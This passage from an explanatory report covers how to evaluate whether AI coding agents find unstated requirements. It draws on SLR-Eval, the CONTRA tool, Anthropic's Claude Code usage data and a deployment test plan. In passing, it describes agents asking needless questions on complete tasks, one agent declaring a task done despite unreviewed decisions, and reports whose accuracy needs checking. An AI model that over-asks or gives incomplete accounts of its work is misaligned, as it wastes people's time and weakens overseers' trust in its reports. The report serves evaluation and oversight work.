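The researchers turned the experts' comments into 1,726 criteria, weighted by importance. An agent gains credit for matching a criterion and loses credit for contradicting one. A score of 1 means the agent matched everything the experts concluded. The best of 23 agents, which used Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447, and all 23 missed the same 35.6% of the criteria. Omissions made up 58% of the faults, and agents found 22.8% of them on average, a lower share than for ambiguous, inconsistent or ineffective parts of a proposal.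 Agents spent 36% to 65% of their tool calls reading code and only 6% to 16% on older proposals and discussions, where the projects often record the reasons for their rules.

SLR-Eval is probably the best existing test of whether agents can find real omissions, but it covers only those the expert reviewers noticed. If an agent finds a requirement that all the reviewers missed, its score doesn't change, because nobody can tell from the discussion whether the agent is right. Yet that requirement could be the agent's most valuable finding. Researchers could return to these unscored suggestions a year later and check whether the finished feature ran into any of the problems the agent raised.

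A company can do something similar with its own work by collecting requirements that came to light only after delivery. For each one, it would restore a copy of the systems and records as they were before the task, give the agent the original instruction, and see whether the agent finds what the company missed. SLR-Eval likewise removed later code and discussions so that the agent couldn't look up the answer. This method is slow and misses any requirement whose violation nobody has noticed yet. Each case also becomes less useful once someone adds the rule to the agent's standing instructions.

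The company can find cases worth checking before anyone complains. The CONTRA study includes a tool that lists the decisions an agent made without instructions. In a demonstration, a developer asked an agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a program for fetching web pages. The agent said it was done, but Brotli needed a newer version of another component than the program required. The developer hadn't said what should happen for people with the older version. The tool listed the agent's decision about this, along with four others, for the developer to review.

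On 40 other tasks, the tool combined the decisions in the agent's own report with those found by an independent AI reviewer. The agent reported 146 decisions and the reviewer found 173. Of the 262 decisions on the combined list, 57 came from both, 89 only from the agent and 116 only from the reviewer. Applying the capture-recapture method to that overlap suggests a total of about 443 decisions (173 × 146 / 57), of which about 181 were on neither list. The true number could be higher, because models from the same family produced both lists, or lower, because the tool matched entries by their wording and may have counted some decisions twice.

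Tests could also include users who don't know the answer. The same backup task, with the same hidden contract, could have three versions.

| Who knows about the contract | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| The engineer | The agent asks her and keeps the backups |
| Only the account manager | The agent finds out whom to ask and keeps the backups |
| Nobody the agent can reach | The agent leaves the backups where someone can still restore them, and reports what it couldn't find out |

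A fourth version with no contract would catch agents that never delete anything. The test measures what an agent does when asking fails, but it doesn't cover requirements that nobody knows, because the author still has to invent the contract.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Data from everyday use avoid the problems of invented tasks and simulated users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted it more as tasks became more complex, but the agent's own stops rose faster. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

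Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of stops and interruptions. The table gives the most common ones.

| Why Claude stopped | % | Why people interrupted | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32 |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21 | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
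| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 | They had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12 | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7 |
| To get approval before acting | 11 | To change the requirements | 5 |

Only 13% of the stops were mainly about an incomplete request, although a choice between approaches can also reveal a missing requirement. The 32% of interruptions that supplied context or corrections are perhaps more informative, because in at least some of those cases Claude could presumably have asked for the information before the person interrupted.

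How often an agent asks questions doesn't show whether it asks the right ones. Suppose 20 out of 100 tasks lack a requirement. One agent asks about exactly those 20, while another asks needless questions on 20 complete tasks and guesses on all the incomplete ones. Both ask on 20% of tasks, so telling them apart requires knowing which tasks were incomplete, and usage data don't include that. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as its planning mode may affect the results.

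A low rate of interruptions is just as hard to interpret. People interrupt only when they notice a problem, and the engineer in the backup task wouldn't have noticed one. The rate also depends on how people supervise the agent. New users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, probably because new users more often approve each action in advance. Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, so an agent could handle deletions very badly and still have an excellent average.

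### A short test plan

Someone about to deploy an agent could test it as follows.

1. *Collect real tasks.* Choose about 30 that the agent will actually do, including some in which people later discovered a missing requirement. Run them on a copy of the company's systems, with the same model, harness and tools that the agent will use in practice.
2. *Make several versions of each.* Write one complete version, one with a missing value and one with an unstated rule that the agent could find in the records or by asking the right person. For a few tasks, make sure nobody can supply the rule. Ask someone who didn't write the tasks to check that each gap is real.
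3. *Include people.* Simulated users are good enough for a first comparison of several agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and checking whether the same agent still comes out ahead. For the backup task, those people should include account managers as well as engineers.
4. *Record more than the final result.* Count finished tasks, broken rules, gaps found and unnecessary questions separately. Complete tasks are essential for the last of these. In the CONTRA study, with the same model, Claude Code asked questions on 5% of complete tasks and another harness, OpenHands, on 32.5%. The company should also note whether it could have undone each mistake and whether the agent's report was accurate.
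5. *Set the pass mark in advance, and run enough tests to support it.* If an agent makes no irreversible mistake in *n* independent runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 5% after 60 runs and 1% after 300. Repeating the same task ten times counts for less than running ten different tasks.
6. *Start with actions that the company can undo.* For the first few months, have someone who knows the rules check a random sample of finished tasks, including those in which the agent asked nothing and nobody complained. Add any missed requirement to the tests, and keep some of the new cases away from the people who write the agent's instructions, so that the next test isn't just a check on rules they have already added.
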